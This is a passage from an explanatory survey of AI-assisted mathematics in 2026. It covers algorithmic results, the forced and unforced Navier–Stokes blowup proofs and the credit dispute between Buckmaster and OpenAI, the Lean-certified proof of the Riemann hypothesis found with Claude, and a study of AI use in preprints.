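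Both beliefs had already been disproved by then. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…*, dated 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. About 15 to 20 other problems are tied to each of the two, so faster algorithms for those follow.

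### Linear programming, polyhedra and spanning trees

OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation on 24 November. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity such as 3x + 2y under constraints such as x + y ≤ 10. Existing polynomial-time methods can take more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Sophie Huiberts (2026) discusses both results in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

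The constraints of a linear program describe a many-sided shape, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture said that a reasonably short path always exists between any two corners. OpenAI's AI disproved this, and the proof checker Lean accepted the disproof. So no rule for choosing edges can guarantee a short path from every starting corner.

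The human role is clearer for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified the work.

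### Why a better exponent need not give a faster program

An improvement in an exponent can be too small to matter. Lowering the exponent of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the running time for a billion numbers, even if each step is as fast as before.

An exponent also does not include the constant factor. Pass calls the new matrix algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. For example, if a method took 10²⁰ × n^2.25 steps, it would beat one that took n^2.81 only for matrices with more than about 10³⁶ rows.

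The constants in the 3-SAT algorithms matter even more because they appear in the exponent. With natural logarithms, the bound for general formulas is below 2ⁿ only if C log log n is less than √log n. Dias and Lima calculate that this requires about 10³² variables if C = 2 and 10¹²⁶ if C = 3, and the latter exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI did not state its constant. Szeider found that on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination of truth values.

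Majdoddin calculated that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods at about 2^33858 clauses. Improvements lowered this to about 2^420, still around 10^126. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm of the same broad type can help below about 2^6000 variables.

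## The Navier–Stokes equations: two results and a dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved, with heavy use of AI, that they can also break down without such a force. OpenAI's result settled a Millennium Prize Problem as written, but it started a dispute over whether the company had benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work.

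### The equations and what blowup means

For a fluid that cannot be compressed, and in suitable units, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and p is its pressure. The first equation is Newton's second law of motion, and its terms have these meanings:

- ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along.
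- ∇p is the effect of pressure, which pushes fluid towards places where the pressure is lower.
- Δu is the effect of viscosity, or internal friction, which evens out differences in velocity.
- f is an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.

The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out. Removing Δu gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

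A solution blows up if it starts out smooth but the fluid's speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid cannot do this because it consists of molecules, so blowup has no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

A limited supply of energy does not prevent blowup. Suppose a vortex shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the vortex now has 1/8 × 4 = 1/2 of its original energy. A shrinking region of the fluid can therefore keep speeding up while containing less and less energy.

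### What the prize problem asks

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the prize problem. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| | In infinite space | In space that repeats periodically |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, smooth solutions always exist | A | B |
| For some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution exists for all time | C | D |

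C and D allow the force to be zero, so a breakdown counts with or without one. But A and B concern only fluids without a force, so C does not contradict A. A fluid might break down when a force pushes it in exactly the right way, but never when left alone.

The force must be smooth because the problem would otherwise be easy. One could choose any flow that blows up, substitute it into the first equation, and define f as whatever is left over. This f would usually become infinite too, so the hard part is making the infinite terms cancel to leave a smooth force.

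According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out of the problem because they had assumed it made no difference. Some may therefore see a forced blowup as a loophole. Liu calls the forced version less interesting and says people expected it to be much easier. Without a force, the fluid's own motion must cause the breakdown. Fefferman made a similar point to Quanta Magazine about fluids without walls, where "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

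### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers

Most recent work on blowup used computers to find a promising flow and then bound the errors in the calculation. Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral thesis, supervised by Diego Córdoba in Madrid. By 2023 the two had proved that solutions to a version of the Euler equations can blow up, though the force they used was not smooth.

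Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains their strategy, which works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a smooth flow that solves the equations with a smooth force.
2. Add a faint ripple with much finer detail. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, so that it becomes strong just before the time of blowup.
3. Choose the ripple so that it almost satisfies the equations by itself. It then needs only a tiny change to the force.
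4. Treat the result as a new starting flow and add an even finer ripple. Repeat this infinitely many times, so that the speed becomes infinite in the limit.

In a shorter post, Tao adds that the ripples have almost no effect on the larger flow, which makes the layers easier to control.

The main difficulty is keeping the force smooth, because infinitely many smooth changes can add up to something that is not smooth. If the nth change to the force has height 1/1000ⁿ and about 100ⁿ waves per unit length, its slope is about 100ⁿ/1000ⁿ = 1/10ⁿ, which shrinks as n increases. But its second derivative is about 100²ⁿ/1000ⁿ = 10ⁿ, which grows without limit. For the total force to be smooth, the heights of the changes must shrink faster than any power of the number of waves grows.

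Alpöge and Buckmaster overcame this difficulty for the Euler equations and two simpler fluid models, with a great deal of help from AI. They released their results, with Lean proofs, just before midnight on 7 September. Tao thought it looked "very feasible" to extend the work to Navier–Stokes soon. OpenAI announced its own proof for Navier–Stokes about 12 hours after their release.

### OpenAI's search with 10,000 agents

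OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began its search after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and it assigned agents running on that model to all the Millennium problems still open. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove statements A and B, while others tried to prove C and D.

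OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to share each group's best ideas with the others.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version, which Liu puts at about 230,000 lines.

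The agents generated about 130 billion tokens solving Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". By the same kind of estimate, each of OpenAI's ten results in August cost only a few hundred dollars to find.

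Scientific American first reported that OpenAI had finished the problem with a single prompt, but the company's account describes much more human involvement. People chose the problems, moved agents between them and arranged for groups to share ideas. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, which would mean that people directed the search but did not supply the mathematics.

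### How the forced blowup works

OpenAI describes its solution as a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner, "like spaghetti". Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University first explained the company's 166-page manuscript in two papers, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026). On 27 November they published a self-contained and simpler proof (Lei and Ren, 2026, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*). The main steps are:

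1. Construct a vortex that shrinks and speeds up around an axis. Its core satisfies the equations exactly with no outside force, and so does the flow farther out.
2. In a ring between the core and the outer flow, the two sides of the equation do not balance. The difference becomes infinite at the moment of blowup, so it cannot serve as a smooth force.
3. Add rapidly oscillating pulses in the ring. Their velocity averages out to zero, but the term (u·∇)u multiplies velocity by velocity, and such products need not average to zero. In the same way, cos x has an average of 0 but cos² x has an average of 1/2. Two families of pulses, at the right strengths, cancel the imbalance on average. This requires the flow in the ring to be unstable.
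4. Correct the remaining errors at finer and finer scales. What is left fades faster than any power of the distance to the point and time of blowup. This remainder is the force, and it stays smooth even at the moment of blowup.

Like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, this one uses a force and adds finer and finer corrections. But their method builds the blowup out of infinitely many layers, whereas here the vortex already blows up and the pulses make the force smooth.

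If the blowup happens at time 1, the speed at the centre grows like 1/(1 − t)^((1+δ)/2), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. With δ = 0, the speed would rise tenfold whenever the time left fell by a factor of 100. Here it rises by a factor between 10 and 10.12. Mathematicians call a blowup Type I if the speed grows no faster than it would with δ = 0, and Type II if it grows faster, as it does here.

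Lei and Ren also show that the force can be arbitrarily weak if the fluid is already moving at the start. This brings the result closer to the unforced problem, but their proof still uses a nonzero force.

Evidence also suggests that removing the force completely would require a different kind of flow. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) shows that flows with some of the main properties of OpenAI's vortex stay smooth if the force is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A force of zero is analytic, so a vortex with these properties cannot blow up without a force.

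### Whether the Lean proof matches the written one

OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains proofs of both C and D for every positive viscosity. These proofs must construct a solution that blows up and also show that no other smooth solution with the same starting flow and force avoids the blowup.

Liu says that people dispute whether the formal statement matches the original one, and cites *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). But that paper accepts that the Lean code establishes the theorem. It objects instead that the code does not confirm OpenAI's written proof.

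In a simple example of how the two can differ, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof, so Lean's check confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

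Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof:

- One written lemma controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, which makes it weaker.
- The written proof and the Lean proof use different bounds on a term involving pressure, and they derive them by different arguments. This bound helps to rule out other solutions.

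Neither mismatch shows that the written proof contains an error, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it does. They argue that experts still need to check it. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. Lei and Ren's proof makes the issue less pressing because it is another written argument for the same theorem, but it does not confirm every lemma in OpenAI's manuscript.

### The unforced results of 20 November

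On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu also released one for the Euler equations. By then there were proofs of blowup for both sets of equations, with and without a force.

| Equations | Outside force | First proof released by | Date in 2026 | Lean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
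| Euler | Yes | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September | Yes |
| Euler | No | OpenAI | 8 September | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | OpenAI | 8 September | About 230,000 lines |
| Navier–Stokes | No | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 20 November | About 600,000 lines |

OpenAI had already released an unforced Euler proof in September. The main advantage of the November proof is that people can read it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes it as a human-readable proof written with heavy AI assistance and formalised in Lean.

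The unforced Navier–Stokes proof uses a flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning it repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales. If each cycle ends with the same pattern at half the size and twice the speed, the next cycle takes a quarter as long. If the first cycle takes 3/4 of a second, the following ones take 3/16, 3/64 and so on. All the cycles together take one second, so the speed doubles infinitely many times within that second.

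Under broad conditions, mathematicians had already ruled out a simpler possibility, a flow that looks the same at every magnification and not just at certain ones. Lei and Ren classify the new blowup as Type I, a different kind from the one in the forced proof.

According to Tao, the two-stage proof follows one of the routes experts had expected to work. A computer first finds a flow that almost satisfies the equations and almost repeats itself. A mathematical argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres needed a similar step.

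Tao writes that Alpöge and Buckmaster "generated" the proof with heavy use of AI. He found the overall strategy clear and the paper "technically human-readable", but thought it needed more work to become a properly written proof. Liu reported later in November that nobody had independently checked the proof and that the numerical part was still unreleased. Other mathematicians could therefore study the strategy and the Lean library, but not repeat the calculations the proof relies on.

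Even so, the result overcomes the main objection to OpenAI's theorem because its proof does not use a force, which some experts had regarded as a loophole.

### The dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI

The two sides agree on much of the background. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for about a year, using several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. They had their forced Euler result by 15 August. OpenAI accepts that they proved it first and that a rumour related to their work prompted its own effort. Buckmaster, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck and others discussed the results on 6 September, before either side had announced anything.

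They disagree about what OpenAI did with the rumour and what it offered. The table compares Buckmaster's account, as Scientific American reported it, with OpenAI's.

| Question | Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI pursue the forced version? | It concentrated on forcing after learning of the pair's work | It gave agents all four versions of the problem |
| Did it use the pair's work? | OpenAI denied that its model had access to his prompts but would not say whether training had included user data | Neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release |
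| What did it offer? | A paper on Navier–Stokes with him as sole author, which would credit the model and exclude Alpöge | A simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority |

Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Live Science used the question as a headline. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

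OpenAI qualified its denial by saying it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it said this was unlikely. According to Scientific American, the two had used Codex throughout their project and thought their prompts were private.

The mathematics makes direct copying unlikely. The pair built their Euler blowup in layers, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof starts from a single collapsing vortex. OpenAI's agents also solved the unforced Euler problem, which the pair had not yet done. But the model could still have learned something useful from their drafts.

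The rumour probably helped OpenAI, even if no data did, because it suggested that a famous problem was within reach. That gave the company a reason to spend millions of dollars on the problem. Hints can be valuable. For example, GPT-5.5 needed only a small one to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

Some of the credit belongs to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who were on neither team. Quanta Magazine writes that both teams relied heavily on their work, and Fefferman calls them the heroes of the story. Their papers were public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

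### Judging novelty when the inputs are private

When an AI system solves an Erdős problem, anyone can search the literature for an earlier solution. After OpenAI's August release, critics could compare its proofs with published papers. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, the possible source was a set of private drafts and prompts, and only OpenAI can check whether they were in its model's training data.

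OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. The prompts could show whether people had suggested using forcing or a particular method, but not what the model had learned during training. To settle that, an independent investigator would have to search the training data for the pair's work. Until companies allow such searches, mathematicians who use AI on unpublished ideas have to rely on the companies' assurances about what happens to those ideas.

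## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that exists only as code

On 20 November 2026, the same day as his unforced Navier–Stokes result with Buckmaster, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it only as Lean code. The Lean community certified the proof within a day, but nobody could yet explain it from beginning to end.

### What the hypothesis says about prime numbers

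The zeta function adds up the reciprocals of the whole numbers, each raised to a power s:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that multiplying 1/(1 − 1/p^s) over all primes p gives the same total as the sum. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that the two agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The zeta function therefore contains information about the primes, even though its sum runs over all the positive whole numbers.

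The sum has a finite total only when the real part of s is above 1, but Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. All its other zeros, called nontrivial, have a real part between 0 and 1. One of them is close to 1/2 + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2, and so lies on the vertical line called the critical line. Riemann wrote that he had put the search for a proof aside "after some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted in Evans, 2025, *The Riemann Hypothesis and other unsolved problems*).

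The zeros control how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Near a large number t, about one number in log t is prime. Integrating this density up to x gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate is less than √x log x / (8π) when x is at least 2,657.

| x | Primes up to x | Error in the estimate | Limit under the hypothesis |
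|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 | 550 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | 1.1 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 24,739,954,287,740,860 | 21,949,555 | 1.65 billion |

Each zero adds a wave to the error, with a height that grows roughly like x^β, where β is the zero's real part. Any zeros off the critical line would come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so one of each pair would have a real part above 1/2. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually produce errors of order x^0.9, which at x = 10¹⁸ is about 16 million times √x.

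The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are versions of the zeta function with extra weights. One of them is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, which distinguishes primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 from those that leave remainder 3. Up to a million, there are 39,175 of the first kind and 39,322 of the second. If the generalised hypothesis is true, such counts stay close together for every divisor. Mathematicians also use the name for claims about much broader families of functions, but Alpöge's proof does not cover those claims.

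### August: two thirds of the zeros

Anthropic had published a partial result in August. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) proved that at least two thirds of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning the function has a nonzero slope there. The previous record was 5/12, or about 42%. A refinement raised the share to 67.25%, and the same result holds for Dirichlet L-functions.

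Hugh Montgomery had shown in 1973 that two thirds of the zeros are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Claude found a way to do without that assumption. The proof takes the zeros in a range of heights and builds a matrix from them. The matrix's eigenvalues add up to about the number of zeros, and a calculation with primes shows that their squares add up to about 4/3 of that number. For 300 zeros, the totals would be 300 and 400. If the contributions of different zeros did not overlap, the argument would be as follows:

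1. A simple zero on the line contributes an eigenvalue of 1, which adds 1 to each total.
2. A double zero on the line contributes an eigenvalue of 2. It adds 2 to the first total and 4 to the second.
3. A pair of zeros off the line contributes a positive and a negative eigenvalue that add up to 2, such as 3 and −1. The positive one is above 2, so the squares add up to more than 4.
4. Zeros that are not both simple and on the line therefore add at least 2 each to the second total, on average. If there are k of them, the second total is at least 300 + k. Since it is 400, k is at most 100.

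The contributions do overlap, and Claude's main new step was an inequality that gives the same bound anyway.

This method could not have led to a proof of the full hypothesis. It cannot detect zeros off the critical line if they make up a vanishing share of the total, and it works equally well for some related functions known to have such zeros. Claude's estimate of the limit for arguments of this kind is about 68%.

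Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it, according to Anthropic's account quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR's survey of discovery rates. But the paper credits Sumner with guiding the investigation. It describes a single interactive session, for which Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, written by Claude from its own logs, lists sixty launches by a coordinator. Alpöge and Ralph Furman then independently rederived the argument, and the paper comes with a Lean proof.

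### October: a zero-free strip

OpenAI's October release included a quasi-Riemann result, which excludes zeros with real parts above some fixed number θ below 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the case θ = 1/2. Earlier theorems had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows higher up the strip, so they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. With a fixed θ, the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows no faster than about x^θ.

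The August and October results complement each other. Claude's theorem puts most zeros on the critical line but allows the others to be anywhere in the critical strip. A quasi-Riemann theorem confines every zero to a narrower strip but does not show that any of them are on the line.

### November: 17 million lines and a four-page note

Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude over months of work to reach the proof, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). His published timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore AI-assisted, while the August theorem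 was closer to autonomous.

The release consisted of the Lean code and a four-page note. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reports that the code has 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no explanation. The code is about seven times the size of Mathlib. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

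The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge said that the cynical explanation for the timing was false.

### What is known of the strategy

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov developed to count solutions of equations in finite number systems, where a version of the Riemann hypothesis had already been proved. Suppose you can find a nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 that has a zero repeated at least 10 times at every solution. It has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition, so there are at most 100 solutions. For a given degree, the more times the zero is repeated at each solution, the better the bound.

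This idea is hard to apply to ordinary whole numbers. To test whether a polynomial vanishes repeatedly at a point, mathematicians check its derivatives there, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude suggested using a chain of about √x lifts to study the primes up to x, which is about 1,000 lifts for x = 1,000,000.

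*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide linked to the Lean code, divides the argument into three stages:

1. **Arithmetic.** The proof constructs weighted sums over primes, with the expected value subtracted. For any small ε > 0, it shows that such a sum is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as one likes. With Y = 10,000, this range would end at 1,000,000.
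2. **Analysis.** A zero with a real part above 1/2 would make the sum swing up and down by a larger power of x. The weights prevent the effects of a zero from cancelling out, so the sum would break the bound for some large Y. There is therefore no such zero.
3. **Symmetry.** Any zero with a real part below 1/2 would have a partner above 1/2. The second stage rules that out, so every nontrivial zero lies on the line.

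The analysis needs only an upper bound on the sum, because a swing in one direction is enough for a contradiction. Lean has also checked the second and third stages separately, with the bound from the first stage as an assumption.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. After a very early look, Tao wrote that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and highly symmetric functions. Much of this material was missing from Mathlib, so Claude had to formalise it. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that volunteers had analysed the proof and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, while the rest builds the tools for that argument.

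### The certification of 21 November

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described more than a year earlier:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean gives the zeta function a value at 1, the only point where mathematicians leave it undefined.

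The Lean and Mathlib communities applied Buzzard's four questions to Alpöge's code and declared "full confidence" in the proof:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the original? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
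| Does it prove that statement? | Comparator and con-leche both matched the theorem to a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel accepted it, as did con-leche, con-ron and several other independent checkers |

This is unusually strong evidence. The short statement was public long before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to make the proof easier. Breitner created con-leche, the checker with its own proof of consistency, shortly before the community needed it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

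Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, including part of the official Comparator run. By then volunteers had combined the proof with an existing Lean library to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality states that for every n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n log log n. Comparator fully checked the combined proof.

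### Later checks and the generalised hypothesis

The certificate of 21 November names only the original hypothesis. Alpöge's code contains four more theorems, which state the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked all five theorems. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file compiled, that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted them.

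The generalised statements need more careful reading because their wording comes from the release, not from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines each clause. Two of the statements apply only to zeros with a real part strictly above 0, and they would be false without this restriction. For example, leaving the even numbers out of the zeta sum gives (1 − 1/2^s)ζ(s), whose first factor is zero near s = 9.06i, where the real part is 0.

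On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version of the proof, which they had written with Claude. Volunteers had tried deleting unused code from the original, but this removed at most 8% and the result never compiled. Sernau's team instead rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. The new version builds in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer if Mathlib is already compiled, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

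The rewrite also made a complete check easier. Rubinstein ran Comparator on all five theorems, and all six checkers accepted the proof after five hours. Sutherland repeated the run in a sandbox and got the same result. The generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions therefore has machine verification comparable to that of the original, although it does not appear in the communities' joint certificate. The short version rewrites the same argument, so it is not an independent proof, unlike Anthropic's refutation of ETH, which was independent of OpenAI's.

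### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

A Lean proof lets mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. This is already useful because thousands of published results that assume the hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption. The mathematicians who proved them benefit even if they do not understand theta lifts.

Understanding the proof matters more when someone wants to extend it. To prove the hypothesis for a broader family of L-functions, for example, a mathematician must know which steps depend on special features of Dirichlet L-functions, and the kernel's check does not show this.

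De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, so they do not count results like this one as proofs. The disagreement is partly about what the word "proof" means. Even under their definition, the Lean code establishes that the theorem is true, so "empty" is too strong. But they are right that the code lacks much of what mathematicians usually want from a proof.

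### Progress on a readable account

Several people are trying to explain the proof. Sernau's team released an edition designed for reading alongside the compact one, with documentation and about 300,000 lines of code. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the same number of lines per page as in Alpöge's 250,000-page draft. The estimate is rough because compact code may need more explanation per line.

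Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language. The guide does not fully prove any of the thirteen.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that needs information about a sum over primes only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). It too leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. These accounts explain how a bound on primes leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but readers still have to turn to the Lean code to learn why the bound holds.

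Many mathematicians want an explanation of the proof. On 1 December, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Masullo's 940-page draft

On the day Alpöge's proof attempt appeared, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it for months. Vakil had planned to wait another year before releasing it.

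About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, which they had found with different AI models. Torres does not say whether Masullo can repair them. Experts had read the draft for months without settling whether it was correct, even though it was written for people to read. Volunteers established within a day that the theorem in Alpöge's almost unreadable code was true.

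## Which kinds of problem were solved, and how experts value the answers

By December 2026, AI systems had answered hundreds of open problems, enough to test three common claims: that AI mainly finds counterexamples, that it mainly recombines known methods, and that it succeeds on problems people have neglected. All three claims fit the results from early 2026 better than those from the autumn. Leading mathematicians disagree about how much the answers are worth.

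### Open problems in 32,944 papers

The broadest evidence comes from ordinary research papers rather than company announcements. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to fill in a questionnaire from the text of each paper: whether the authors said they had used AI, what they used it for, and which open problems the paper addressed. The model had to support its answers with quotations from the paper.

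In 3,575 papers the authors disclosed some use of AI. In 1,712 of these, AI had done substantive mathematical work, most often by helping to construct a proof. Such papers made up 1.4% of submissions in March and 14.1% in the first 20 days of August. The share differs greatly between fields:

| Field | Papers with substantive AI use | Share of the field's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 40 | 13.1% |
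| Combinatorics | 397 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 135 | 8.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 95 | 6.5% |
| Probability | 110 | 6.4% |
| Partial differential equations | 67 | 2.2% |
| Dynamical systems | 22 | 1.9% |

AI may be better at combinatorics than at differential equations, and people in some fields may also be quicker to try AI or more willing to admit using it. Jin and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

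The 1,712 papers contain 717 records of named open problems. By the authors' own descriptions, 510 records (71%) are full solutions, 93 are partial solutions, 103 concern problems that remain open, and 11 are unclear. Jin and colleagues warn that they did not check the mathematics and could not detect undisclosed AI use, and that volunteers were still checking a sample of the model's answers by hand.

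Their list of the 50 oldest problems with a reported solution includes some that had already been solved and one that is listed twice. The first entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which says that the only positive integers x for which x² + 7 is a power of 2 are 1, 3, 5, 11 and 181. Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured this in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the 2026 paper probably formalises a known result. Another entry is the theorem about primitive sets that Lichtman had already proved. The sum-product conjecture appears twice because two papers claim to disprove it. The papers therefore solved fewer than 510 different open problems, though nobody knows how many fewer.

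### A catalogue that sorts results by what the AI did

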